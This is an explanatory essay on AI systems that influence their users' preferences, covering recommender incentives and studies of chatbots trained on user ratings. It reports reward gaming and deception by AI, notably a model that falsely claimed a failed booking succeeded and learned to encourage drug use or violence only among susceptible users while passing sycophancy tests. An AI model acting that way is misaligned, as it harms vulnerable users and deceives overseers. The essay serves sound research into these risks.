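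The two routes work better together. Suppose a task triggers 30 approval requests, one of them for a harmful action, and the user reads one request in ten. She has a 10 per cent chance of catching it. If a second model instead shows her only the three actions it rates riskiest, that list includes the harmful one 70 per cent of the time, and she reads 80 per cent of the requests on such a short list, her chance rises to 56 per cent. The model's inference determines when she is asked, but she still makes the decision. This is safe only if the scope settings limit the damage from the 27 actions she never sees.

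Both routes concern what the user wants and give bystanders no say. The researchers whose names Ash published had no settings to adjust and no approval request to refuse. A second model comparing Ash's post with its owner's request to summarise the previous day might well have approved the post. The researchers could be protected only by a limit that someone else had set, or by an agent that took their interests into account without being told to.

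## Predicting people in order to influence them

Checking an agent's actions against what its user wants works only if the agent does not change what she wants. When its reward depends on how she reacts, it can increase that reward by serving her better or by changing her so that she reacts more favourably, and a more accurate model of her goals helps it do either.

### A recommender that narrows its user's tastes

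Suppose a video app earns 1 point per click and recommends one video per step. If it leaves a user's broad tastes alone, she clicks half the time, so it earns 0.5 per step. It could instead show her nothing but videos about one football club. She clicks on only 30 per cent of them for the first five steps, but by then she has become a devoted fan and clicks on 80 per cent. Over H steps, where H is at least 5, the two approaches earn

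Leave her tastes alone: 0.5H

Narrow them: 5 × 0.3 + 0.8 × (H − 5) = 0.8H − 2.5

Narrowing yields more than not narrowing when the horizon H exceeds about 8.3 steps. Over 8 steps it yields 3.9, compared with 4 without narrowing, and over 100 steps it yields 77.5, compared with 50. If the app uses a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon, narrowing yields more when the factor is above about 0.83.

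The app predicts her clicks correctly throughout. Rewarding it for her satisfaction instead of her clicks might not help, because once she has become a fan, she may enjoy her football videos more than she ever enjoyed the mixture.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model such cases by letting the machine's action change θ. Their transition probabilities, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), cover both the next state of the world and the person's next preferences. They prove a general version of the football result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that adds up the person's reward at each moment over a long enough horizon will cause the change.

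Shortening the horizon does not reliably solve the problem. An app that looks only five steps ahead would not change the user's tastes, but it would use clickbait, which earns clicks now and loses her trust later, because it would not count a loss that comes after those five steps.

### Incentives that training can uncover

Many developers train recommenders on immediate clicks, so the systems have no obvious incentive to change users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that this protection can be fragile. They call an incentive "present" if acting on it would improve performance, "revealed" if the learning algorithm would pick it up given enough training, and "pursued" if the system acts on it.

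In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent trained to maximize only its immediate reward should never cooperate, and with a simple learning algorithm it almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Many of the agents then learned to cooperate. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better, so selection kept them, even though each copy still learned only from its immediate reward.

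The same addition to a simulated news recommender made its predictions more accurate and changed the simulated readers' interests faster and further. A company that runs several recommenders for months and keeps the one with the most clicks could produce a similar effect without intending to. But the simulation assumes that articles change readers, so it can't show how much real readers change.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different environment at every step. In the football example, a learner that had started to narrow one user's tastes would move on before it could collect the extra clicks. This worked well in their simple tests but not in the news simulation.

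### Putting a price on changed preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a new recommender would change people before anyone deploys it. They train a neural network on past recommendations and clicks to estimate users' preferences and how what users see changes them. The recommender's reward then adds up three scores for each item a user picks: its value by her current tastes, by her original tastes, and by the tastes she would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for how she would have changed naturally.

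A football video is still worth only 0.3 when judged by the football fan's original tastes. If those tastes would not have changed on their own, each step after the narrowing earns 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.4, while leaving her alone earns 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so narrowing no longer gives a higher total over any horizon.

The table shows the total scores of three recommenders with simulated users, in an experiment where the training and scoring used the users' true preferences:

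| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but it changed people's tastes so much that its choices would have been worth almost nothing to them by their original tastes. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. The paper calls that reduction slight, though a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

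A system should be expected to score well on measures it was trained to maximise. More usefully, the penalised recommender still scored far better when the researchers trained it on a learned model of the users, which is all a real company would have. But they chose a simulation that rewards manipulation, and real preferences may be much harder to predict.

### Language models that learn whom to manipulate

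A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings has the same kind of incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the ratings, let the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process.

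When every user gave feedback that harmful replies could exploit, the model began producing such replies within a few rounds. In one setting, the model was supposed to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, it learned to encourage users tempted by drugs or violence.

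Most people seeking that kind of help would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2 per cent. The model still learned to encourage those users, while behaving properly with the rest. It could recognise them from background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although the effect didn't require that cue.

An invented example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose an ordinary user approves of 80 per cent of honest replies and 10 per cent of harmful ones, while a susceptible user approves of 30 per cent of honest replies and 90 per cent of harmful ones.

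| The model's replies | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest to everyone | 79.0% |
| Harmful to everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful only to the susceptible 2% | 80.2% |

Targeting raises average approval by just over one percentage point. Training can optimise for that gain, but a developer watching the average would see only a slightly more popular chatbot. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity also didn't detect the change, as the trained model's scores didn't differ from the original's when 2 per cent of users were susceptible.

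The fixes Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding safety data to the training mix did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the data, yet it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better overall. In the booking task, though, it stopped the model from lying but not from steering people away from booking, which is harder to notice.

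The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful with this training. The researchers used no real people and designed the susceptible users to reward bad advice. The experiments show what training on ratings can produce if even a few such users exist.

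### What real users reward

Real people do reward some of this behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of a set of Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer in the wrong.

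In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than those who got a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In a separate experiment, telling people whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no significant difference to either effect. The study measured people's intentions straight after reading or chatting, not their later behaviour. It tested models of GPT-4o's generation, so its rates may not hold for current models.

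Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. Milder problems were more common, and about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

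In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up to flagged interactions more often than to the average interaction. Approval was well below average only where people appeared to have acted or judged against their own values, often with regret. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, and most of those who acted on such beliefs expressed no regret. Developers therefore can't rely on users to report this kind of harm.

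In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive to mislead people is present in these ratings, but it is less clear whether training reveals it. Sharma and colleagues used a preference model, which developers use to score answers during training, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference. This barely changed the share of harmful answers. The result is somewhat reassuring about that one preference model, but it also means that selecting answers with it did little to reduce the harmful ones.

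Neither study tested whether a deployed chatbot singles out susceptible people. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, and they warn that their classifiers are too imprecise to give exact rates.

### Engaging with people and managing them

In his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson drew a distinction that helps explain what is wrong with such influence. People usually take a participant attitude to one another. They care what others mean by their actions, and respond with gratitude, resentment or forgiveness. They can also take an objective attitude, which treats someone as a thing "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson observes that a person with a wholly objective attitude can talk to someone, and even negotiate with him, but can't reason with him.

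This distinction differs from the one between hazard models and goal-directed models. A factory arm that stops when a worker comes close treats her objectively, in Strawson's sense, because it takes precautions against her, but it adjusts only its own movements. The video app has far more information about what its user wants, and uses it to influence her. The cars that reversed at a junction to make drivers go first also influenced people, on a small scale.

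An app may have no attitudes at all, but the people who build it do, and its behaviour can be more or less responsive to reasons. Suppose a user tells an app why its advice is wrong for her. If she is right and the advice changes, the app has responded to her reasons. But if it only uses her objection to pick a better tactic for getting her to comply, it is managing her, whether or not it has attitudes.

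Some argue that managing people wrongs them even when it benefits them, because a competent adult is entitled to run her own life by her own judgement. Someone who manages her tells her whatever will lead her to the right decision, whether or not it is true or relevant. Her decision then no longer depends on her judgement, even if it turns out well.

Suppose an app gets a smoker to quit by falsely telling her that her lung scan shows a shadow. She is healthier and may be glad she quit, but she would still have good reason to resent the lie when she found out. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that people have to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgements for theirs risks disempowering them, "however well-intentioned". Some users in their data had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later said of the words, "it wasn't me".

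The argument is weak at the step about choosing whatever works. Everyone who gives advice picks their words partly for effect, and a doctor who reminds the smoker of her young children is using a true and relevant fact because it will move her. The argument is strong against lies and against pressure that works only while the person doesn't notice it, but it has little force against true, relevant facts chosen for their effect.

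### Care, medicine and public safety

People who look after others manage them all the time, often rightly. A carer may distract a man with dementia instead of telling him for the tenth time that his wife has died. Strawson thought the objective attitude appropriate towards very young children and people with serious mental illness. He described parents as moving gradually from the objective attitude to the participant attitude as a child grows up.

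Sharma and colleagues say that in an acute crisis, a person's immediate safety should come before empowerment. They also point out that medical ethics puts so much weight on patients' autonomy and interests partly because doctors have great power over what patients believe and which treatments they get. Strawson's own example is a psychoanalyst, who suspends the ordinary attitudes toward a patient to make that suspension unnecessary.

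Public safety measures can change people's behavior without persuading them. A speed bump slows all drivers down, including those who disagree with it. But drivers can see the bump and know what it is for, and residents can ask the council to remove it. When an app privately works out which message will influence each user, users can't see this happening, don't know its purpose, and have no comparable way to ask for its removal.

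These cases show that managing people is not always wrong, but they also support the claim that benefit alone does not justify it. Either the person must be temporarily unable to decide, or she or her community must have agreed to the arrangement and be able to inspect and reverse it. The exception for people who can't decide is easy to abuse, because a system can avoid the need for agreement by classing its user as incapable. The reasoning that Williams and colleagues recorded constantly appeals to the user's own good, which is a reason to be wary of letting the system judge who is incapable.

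### When influence is what someone wants

Now suppose the numbers from the video app describe piano lessons. A student rates each lesson 0.5 if the teacher sticks to familiar songs. She rates lessons on unfamiliar pieces only 0.3, but after five of them her taste changes and she rates such lessons 0.8. Most people would call this good teaching.

A rule based only on these numbers must treat the teacher and the app alike. The penalty on changed preferences that protected the football fan would also keep the student on familiar songs. Judging by her original tastes would do the same, because the new pieces would always be worth 0.3. Carroll and colleagues make this point in their 2024 paper, where the same mathematical problem describes desirable or undesirable influence depending on the situation it is taken to represent.

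They compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and each one either permits bad influence in some cases or forbids too much. Several of them fail in the case of a person who wants to quit smoking. On Monday, she asks an app to talk her out of smoking, whatever she says later. On Friday night, she craves a cigarette and tells the app to stop.

- If the app may not change how her preferences would have developed without it, and she would have gone on smoking, it can't help her.
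- If it follows her preferences at each moment, it helps on Monday and gives in on Friday. Over a long enough horizon, it may also learn to soothe her worries about smoking, because a contented smoker is easier to satisfy.
- If it judges by her earliest preferences, it helps her quit, but only because it met her on a Monday. If it had met her on Friday, it would have defended the cigarettes.
- If it judges by her final preferences, it can count on her gratitude as an ex-smoker. Someone it had turned into a conspiracy theorist might be just as grateful.
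- If it may act only when every version of her prefers the result to having no app, the craving version has a veto.

Judging by earlier preferences can also hold people to ambitions they later regret. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it won't make him happy. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one long after he had come to hate the life.

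Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that following people's intentions is not enough, because an AI system can reshape those intentions. They suggest protecting people's long-term control over their lives as a separate goal. In their simulations, AI influence changed people's values drastically even when it was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences, and they also suggest hard limits on AI influence.

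A hard limit would stop the piano teacher as well as the video app. A broader concern for agency handles the smoker's case better, since addiction reduces her control over her life and quitting could restore some of it. But this approach still needs a definition of agency. If agency is measured by counting her options, as empowerment does, locking the cigarettes away would reduce it. Treating her needs as constraints, as Bajcsy and Fisac propose, doesn't settle whether quitting is a need or a choice. Mitelut and colleagues also want AI systems to gradually take over from people the job of judging effects on agency. An app that overruled the smoker to protect her future agency would again be managing her.

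Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment is more useful here because it also covers the means of influence. Under it, an interaction is disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less in line with her values. An app that reminds the smoker of her reasons on Monday doesn't disempower her, but one that invents a lung scan does, even if she quits. The definition doesn't settle whether Monday's wish or Friday's is the authentic one. Sharma and colleagues could also usually measure only the potential for harm, because conversations rarely reveal a person's real values.

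She could settle that herself in advance. On Monday, she might agree that the app will tell her only the truth, and that if she asks it to stop, it will do so the next morning. The delay gives the craving time to pass but doesn't bind her permanently. If she became terminally ill and decided she would rather enjoy her cigarettes, she would have to wait only one night. The football fan made no such agreement with her video app.
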